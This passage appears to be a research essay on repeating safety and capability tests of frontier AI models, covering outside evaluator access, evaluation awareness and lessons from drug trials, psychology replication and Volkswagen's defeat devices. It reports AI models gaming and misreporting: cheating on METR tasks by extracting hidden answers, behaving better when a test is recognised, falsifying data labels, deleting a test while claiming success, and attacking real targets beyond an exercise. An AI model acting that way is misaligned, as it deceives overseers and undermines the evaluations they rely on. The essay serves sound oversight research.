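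Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad news because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. The right to publish refusals is valuable because it reduces that ambiguity. Readers won't learn from a refusal what the evaluator would have found, but they will know that there was something to look at and that OpenAI chose not to show it.

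Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other unpublished information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, so if it finds that one deceives people, the public will not see that finding. The committee will see it in the unredacted report.

Apollo Research has slightly different rules, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give a statement, Apollo can say so.

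NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees are useful because "They tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

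Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By early December, Apollo was dissatisfied too. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

The arrangement still gives outsiders material they have rarely had, and no law forced OpenAI to offer it. But the first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they will not repeat most of the capability tests reported in OpenAI's system cards. They are also temporary. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least quarterly, whereas Transluce has six weeks and intends to return in early 2027.

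Assessors may also have to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice for security flaws, and it protects users. But OpenAI may have changed the model by the time a finding is published, and somebody then has to test again to find out whether the fix worked.

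### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies also ask outsiders to judge their reasoning. Anthropic's risk reports argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy and other materials. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review of a section on automated research because it expected Anthropic to revise the section. METR also committed to updating the review again if the revisions materially changed its opinion, which is a re-evaluation trigger that it imposed on itself.

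METR's review, published on 20 October 2026, dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

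METR could also see examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding them, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it, but a careful reader of the public report would still have come away with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

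An evaluator can warn readers when redacted material is important to its conclusions without revealing that material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the redacted material was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

The reason for METR's agreement in October also matters for retesting. If a finding of low risk depends on a model's limited abilities, it becomes less reliable as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

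On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

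### Why developers limit access

Developers have some strong reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Carefully chosen requests for word probabilities can reveal a model's size and other details of its design, which are trade secrets. An evaluator who learns how to get past a company's filters holds information that attackers would want. A dishonest evaluator given a version of the model without refusals could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that people who evaluate several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

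Honest evaluators can also cause accidents. OpenAI describes a hacking test involving its models in which someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one. According to an investigation by the security firm Irregular, the model also found login details and used them to operate the site. Each outside group that a company lets test a capable model adds another environment where a similar mistake could happen.

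Outside testing also takes up the time of busy specialists, who have to set up secure access, answer questions and check what information leaves the company. Some tests are also too expensive for most outsiders to repeat. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It judged that few outside groups had the infrastructure or expertise to do the same, so it asked them to review its methods instead. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them. A review like this can catch a badly designed experiment, but not an unlucky or selectively reported run.

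Charnock and colleagues argue that technical safeguards and practices from other industries can probably handle most of these problems. Evaluators can work on the company's premises or through an interface that never exposes the weights, with accounts that expire and logs of what they did. They also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already undergo outside assessments that the law does not require. I find that last argument weak, because those assessments are some evidence that companies benefit from the limited access they give now, but little evidence that they would benefit from giving more.

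Security is a good reason to control who can access a model and to remove dangerous details from a report, but a much weaker reason to stop an evaluator from publishing that a score fell from 99% to 90%. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, but scores like these rarely reveal any.

### Barriers that need no refusal

Often a company doesn't need to refuse a retest, because outsiders can't repeat tests on a retired model unless somebody else has a copy. Facchini ran into this problem a year after the original bias tests. Companies have ordinary reasons to retire models, such as freeing expensive hardware for newer ones. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps later retests possible, but outsiders still need Anthropic to run the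 models for them.

A silent update has a similar effect because, as Abraham and Bucknall found, outsiders can rarely check which version of a model they are testing. If the new score is lower than the published one, the company can reply that the model has changed. Even if the scores match, the tester has learned how the current product performs but little about the original claim.

A contract can let customers test a product but forbid them to publish the results. The best-known example is the DeWitt clause in database licences. In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark on which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to bar customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied the rule.

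The main AI services have mostly not banned users from publishing test results. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use had no such ban, but they did forbid users to bypass safety measures or rate limits. This is a particular problem for safety research, because anyone who repeats a jailbreak test is trying to bypass a safety measure, and the company could close their account. Testers can ask for permission first, but then they need the developer's consent to repeat the test.

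Terms can also encourage replication. Amazon's cloud service, which offers many companies' models, has long let customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include everything needed to repeat the tests. In return, Amazon may test the customer's own products and publish the results. These terms seem much better than the DeWitt clause for everyone except companies whose products perform badly.

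### Who gets credit for a repeat

Even with full access, machine-learning researchers have little career incentive to repeat a company's tests. They build careers on new methods and findings, and a paper that reports the same score as last year's paper is hard to publish at a leading conference. To encourage replication, an annual reproducibility challenge has invited researchers and students to repeat published work since 2018, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives a certification to good replications. These efforts mostly concern academic papers, where researchers can share their code. If someone spends weeks confirming a claim in a company's system card, the company may replace the model before the resulting paper is published.

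Checklists put some of the burden on the people who make the original claim. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, asks authors whether they have reported error bars and given enough detail for others to repeat the work. Under its guidelines, authors should also disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments did, such as on failed attempts they left out. An author who reports one experiment but ten times the computing it needed evidently tried other things, although readers still don't learn how many or how they turned out.

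Companies that announce scores in a blog post never have to fill in this checklist. EvalCards, a form that researchers proposed in 2025, and the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues are meant to standardise how scores are reported wherever they appear. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for the work of outside evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its assessment at OpenAI.

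Developers fill in any form about unreported runs themselves, so a developer that withholds a rerun can also leave it off the form. To check the answer, an outsider would need the company's own record of every test it started. Transluce will be able to read a large number of transcripts from earlier runs at OpenAI, but these do not amount to a complete list.

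## Whether a model itself can benefit from being tested only once

People decide whether to repeat a test, but the model's own behaviour also affects how far anyone can trust a single good result. The weakest claim is that selection keeps whichever versions happen to pass, including unsafe ones. Such selection certainly occurs. A stronger claim is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the evidence for this is mixed. The strongest claim is that a model acts to stop anyone from checking a good result, but no public evidence shows a model doing this.

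### Versions that pass by luck

Luck plays a part when a safety test decides which versions go ahead, as it does in picking the best-scoring of several variants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate versions are unsafe, every safe version passes, and each unsafe one has a 30% chance of passing. Then 860 versions pass, and 60 of them are unsafe. The test helps a lot, cutting the unsafe share from 20% to 7%, but most of those 60 would fail a second, independent test. They benefit from the missing retest only in the sense that they survive, as bacteria do when a patient stops taking antibiotics too soon.

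Before releasing GPT-6 Astra widely to its staff, OpenAI ran alignment tests that could block the release. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also selects for models that pass those particular tests, especially if a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes. OpenAI partly guarded against this by building some of the tests after Astra's training ended. In one of them, the model encounters a warning or restriction during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. OpenAI cannot have trained Astra on that test, so the improvement probably extends to similar situations.

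### How often models recognise a test

Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days. The model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at very high effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. In OpenAI's own simulation of coding work, 9.6% of Astra's runs showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% of Sol's.

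Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and concludes that future Astra models will always be aware they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. This conclusion goes beyond the published rates, but it is a prudent assumption for anyone designing a test.

All these figures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed, and warns that monitoring outputs would miss a model that acted on awareness it didn't state.

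At Anthropic, an investigator examines each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

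In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. They also measured how often the model mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning, and how often it considered how someone would grade or monitor it. OpenAI calls the latter metagaming, a term from games for using outside knowledge to choose a move.

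| Source of the transcripts | A copy, when asked, calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Their near-perfect scores show that GPT-5.2 could recognise these tests when asked, but not that it was thinking about them while it worked. A rate of evaluation awareness therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two it measures.

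### Whether recognition improves behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes 2025 work by Apollo Research in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. The model misbehaved covertly more often when they removed passages where it recognised a test, and less often when they added such passages.

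*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a newer, smaller experiment using a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the instructions, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice chose that line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. Still, it suggests that a newer model can respond to a cue that had little effect on its predecessor.

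The main objection is that a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with the decisions they made in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Simply telling a model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

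Tests and real situations are hard to match exactly, so the six models may have done worse in the tests partly because the real situations were easier. That difference would not explain the effect of stating a purpose, which the researchers measured within the tests. The effect may also help to reconcile their result with Fable 5.2's, because the line that peralice added described the benchmark as one that "measures agent behaviour", which comes close to stating a purpose.

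*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* supports the same conclusion. The open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. Grouping both kinds of reasoning as "awareness" would hide this difference.

OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some of the hardest tasks of ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this is weak evidence, because Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI replies in effect that most of this reasoning was about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about the planted shortcut and often attacked it anyway, so suspicion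 alone does not make a model behave. But Astra may respond to suspicion differently from Sol, just as the two Fable models differed.

OpenAI also compared the two models on 54,218 simulated coding tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a drop of 53%. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, the drop was about 57%. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, although unstated awareness still could.

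Recognizing a test can even make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes nobody can be hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

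### No known attempt to prevent a retest

A model could protect a good result only if it knew about the result, expected somebody to check it, and acted to make the check less likely. No public evidence shows a model doing this. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) cites two cases that come somewhat close. GLM-5.3 reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training, and Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a training method reinforces behaviour. METR also lists concealing misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies. None of these is an attempt to stop a test. Models also have little opportunity to stop tests as long as people decide when to run them, which is a good reason to keep that decision with people.

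### Cheating on METR's tests

A model's conduct can make even the first result hard to state. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

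where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of $h$ depends heavily on the tasks where a model starts to fail.

METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

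| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheat as a failure can make the horizon too short, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives Sol credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the fit. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

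METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. UK AISI warns that its monitor may miss some cheating, so its detected rates are lower bounds. Under METR's standard method, any cheat the monitors missed would count as an honest success. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats.

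A model that recognises a benchmark can also get an inflated capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and obtained the test's answers. Rerunning the test would give the model another chance to do so.

### When a second test helps

Repetition works well against chance. If an unsafe model passes each test 30% of the time, independently, it passes two tests 9% of the time and five tests 0.2% of the time. But suppose the model passes only if it can recognise that kind of test, and there is a 30% chance that it can. It will then pass every test of that kind or none of them, so it still passes two tests 30% of the time. In general, if the model passes each test with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results, the chance of passing both is

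$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If an unsafe version passes each test with probability $p = 0.3$ and the results have a correlation of 0.5, it has a 19.5% chance of passing both. In the example of 1,000 candidate versions, a second independent test would cut the number of unsafe versions that pass from 60 to 18. A second test with exactly the same weakness would leave all 60.

Repeating the same test is still the right way to find rare behaviour. In one of Apollo Research's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. But the extra runs could not show what Astra would do in a setting it took for real work.

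To catch behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test, a retest needs different cues and ideally a different apparent purpose, since purpose mattered so much in Hsu and Arnesen's experiments. Even if the model doesn't recognise a test, its behaviour may not match real use, and *A Framework for Eval Awareness* treats these as separate questions. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys remedies, including making tests more like deployment, keeping information about tests out of training, and suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Cam favours filtering information about tests from training data, but says the case for it still rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

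### Checking tests against real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble deployment by reusing real conversations. Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count how often the replacements contain each type of misbehaviour, to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is out, OpenAI applies the same graders to its real conversations and compares the two rates. Because the method includes this second measurement, OpenAI, at least, can see when a forecast was wrong.

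The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and made their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. For types of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes across the releases, while OpenAI's usual content tests correctly predicted 7. The table of GPT-5.2's transcripts shows that the simulated conversations were also no easier for it to tell from real ones.

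The simulations were less successful at forecasting actual rates. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix.

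Rare disasters are harder to detect. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also replays what people asked the old model, so it can miss dangers that appear when a new model gets new tools or attracts new uses. Deliberately difficult tests are still necessary to find both kinds of danger.

Agents are harder to simulate than chat because another model has to invent the results of many of their actions. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would reach 50%. Evaluation awareness appeared in the reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, so simulation was an improvement on ordinary tests but not a full substitute for real use. The two percentages are hard to compare directly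 because different models had produced the original runs.

Outsiders usually cannot repeat these comparisons, because OpenAI and other developers keep users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more often were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates of the misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

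Some users also share real work with researchers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset and from Transluce's own staff, and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert.

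## What other fields learned from requiring repeated tests

OpenAI voluntarily compares its forecasts with real use. US law sometimes requires drug companies to make a similar check, and researchers can now review more than 30 years of results.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began granting "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on early signs that they work, such as shrinking tumours. The company can then sell the drug, but it must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. The FDA and the company agree on a deadline for the trial, typically about 3.5 years after approval.

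Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, checked these deadlines for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021. Of 100 trials that had finished or come due, 54 were late. The FDA had closed the requirements for 27 of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline, and companies had withdrawn three of the drug uses. The other 24 trials were still unfinished and typically 1.8 years overdue.

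*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the US health department's inspector general, gives a milder count. Of 104 approvals with unfinished trials, 35 had passed a planned completion date, four of them by between five and nearly twelve years. The count leaves out every trial that finished late.

A company that already sells a drug has little to gain from a second trial of it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial cancer drugs, and concludes that patients and doctors should treat a delay as a warning. This fits Dye's model, in which people take silence after a known date as bad news. It doesn't prove that companies stall, though, because a trial can produce a clear answer sooner when the drug has a large effect.

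Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug, shows how long the process can take. The FDA approved it in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people. Half of those on Zepzelca alone had died by 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on standard chemotherapy. The company announced the failure on 12 June 2026, and the FDA withdrew that approval on 30 September, by which time patients had been taking the drug for six years. The original finding about tumours may well have been accurate, since the second trial measured survival instead. Zepzelca also caused far fewer serious side effects than chemotherapy.

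Many confirmatory trials never switch to a better measure. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. The FDA later gave 51 of them regular approval, 16 left the market, and 23 were still waiting. Only 25 of the 51 had evidence that patients lived longer. The FDA had confirmed the other 26 on indirect measures, much as a developer might confirm one benchmark score with a similar benchmark. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* used a less strict standard, counting improvements in quality of life as well as survival, and still found a benefit for only 20 of 46 older approvals, although the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval.

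Naci and colleagues estimate that early approval also gave patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, and nobody could have been sure in advance which three. Making every company wait for its final trial would have deprived patients of many of those years, which is a good argument for allowing early sale and then enforcing the follow-up trials.

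Congress strengthened enforcement in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval, and Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) says that it generally intends to. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days, and the FDA must publish that information. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, notes that a company that neglects its trial can lose the approval through a faster procedure. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* considers the FDA's power to fine companies largely unusable since the Supreme Court ruled that only courts can impose such penalties.

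The first of these changes is probably the most useful, because a company that wants approval has a strong reason to start its trial. It is too early to know how much the law has helped, since at the usual 3.5 years, trials for drugs approved in early 2023 came due only in mid-2026.

The FDA also orders follow-up studies of drugs approved by the ordinary route, and the evidence on those is mixed. An article in *JAMA Network Open*, which RAPS's *Study* summarised in July 2026, found that companies had completed the follow-up work for nearly nine in ten drugs that required it. But a completed study can still come too late to protect patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition of a further safety study, which was meant to examine liver damage among other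 risks. By late 2025 the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. The FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

### Naming the outcome in advance

A company that runs its trial can still make a disappointing result look like a success by changing what counts as success. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* questioned 3 of the 24 approvals it reviewed. For two of those three, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan.

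At the usual standard of significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks beneficial rises to $1-0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. Trial registration is meant to stop them from choosing that outcome as their main one afterwards. Researchers have to enter their main outcome in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry the US created under a 1997 law.

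*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large heart-disease trials of drugs or supplements before and after this change. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the trials. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did.

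Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the one the researchers had named as the main outcome. If the researchers had been allowed to change the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported success, nearly the same share as before 2000. Some of the twelve benefits may have been real, but a reader could not have told which.

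Kaplan and Irvin examined several other explanations for the fall:

- Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos. In fact, the share using placebos was about the same, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after.
- Drug companies might have had fewer good ideas to test. But regulators had already approved all the treatments on the basis of earlier trials.
- Ordinary heart care has improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain some of the fall.
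- The institute took part directly in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. It may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

The trials also changed in what they measured. In roughly half of the earlier trials, the main outcome was a measurement such as artery width, weight or blood pressure, which is easier to improve than survival. Most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change does not explain the fall, because among trials that counted such events, the paper's tables show a benefit in 7 of 14 before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

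This does not prove that registration caused the fall. None of the earlier trials registered in advance and all the later ones did, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. The 8% is also unusually low even for very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, found a significant benefit on the main outcome. I still think registration probably explains a good part of the fall, mainly because of those twelve unused successes.

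An AI developer could do the same by naming its benchmarks, harness and number of attempts before it runs anything. The registry's history suggests that someone would have to enforce this. US law gives researchers a year to post their results, but *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average delay was more than a year for studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

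### A hundred psychology experiments

No law makes psychologists repeat their experiments, and for a long time few did. A large group, the Open Science Collaboration, repeated 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials when it could get them. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) reports that 97% of the original studies found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did. On average, the effects in the repeats were half as large as in the originals.

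Different measures of success gave similar results. The repeating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. In 47% of cases, the original effect fell inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval. Even if both studies were the same size and measured the same true effect, the original would fall inside that interval only about 83% of the time, not 95%, because the original result is noisy too.

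The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues disputed the pessimistic interpretation in 2016. They argued that chance alone would make many repeats fail, and that some repeats had changed the experiment. One study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its repeat asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also noted that about 60% of repeats succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the plan beforehand, compared with about 15% of the others. The collaboration replied that researchers may have withheld endorsement because they doubted their own findings.

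A later project tested this objection by repeating ten of the disputed experiments again, with larger samples and plans that experts had reviewed and revised. The revisions made little difference, and most of the effects remained close to zero. This weakens the argument that the earlier repeats of those ten failed because they were poor copies, but it cannot establish the replication rate for psychology as a whole.

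These disputes resemble the one over o3's FrontierMath score, where OpenAI and Epoch AI used different setups. Asking the original testers to approve a plan before anyone sees the new result keeps them from later blaming the setup for a disappointing result. They should not have a veto, since a developer that doubts its score could refuse to approve any plan.

The project drew its studies from ordinary journal issues rather than from famous results already under suspicion, so the share that failed is evidence about published psychology in general. AI evaluation mostly lacks this kind of sampling. The Open Science Collaboration also found that the strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than the characteristics of the teams did. A narrow lead on a benchmark is therefore a better candidate for a retest than a wide one, regardless of who announced it.

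### Volkswagen's diesels on the road

Carmakers already had to retest their products when Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests. A company must show that a new model meets US emissions standards before selling it, and must then test cars that customers have been driving. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tests a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither kind of retest found a problem.

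Researchers at West Virginia University found Volkswagen's excess emissions by measuring the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to the university's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, could meet the standard, so the limit was achievable.

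Volkswagen's software detected the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. When these matched the test procedure, the car turned its emission controls fully on. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a voluntary recall. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones. About 590,000 cars in the US were affected, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

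The EPA's laboratory was independent of Volkswagen, but its tests would have produced the same results however often it ran them. Testers face the same problem with an AI model that recognises a safety benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, whereas a model may learn this behaviour during training without its developer knowing.

Regulators should have been less surprised by the Volkswagen case, because the EPA had accused the company of using a defeat device as early as 1973 and had accused seven makers of truck engines of the same in 1998. The EPA did not tell manufacturers that it would screen for such devices with additional tests until September 2015, a week after accusing Volkswagen again.

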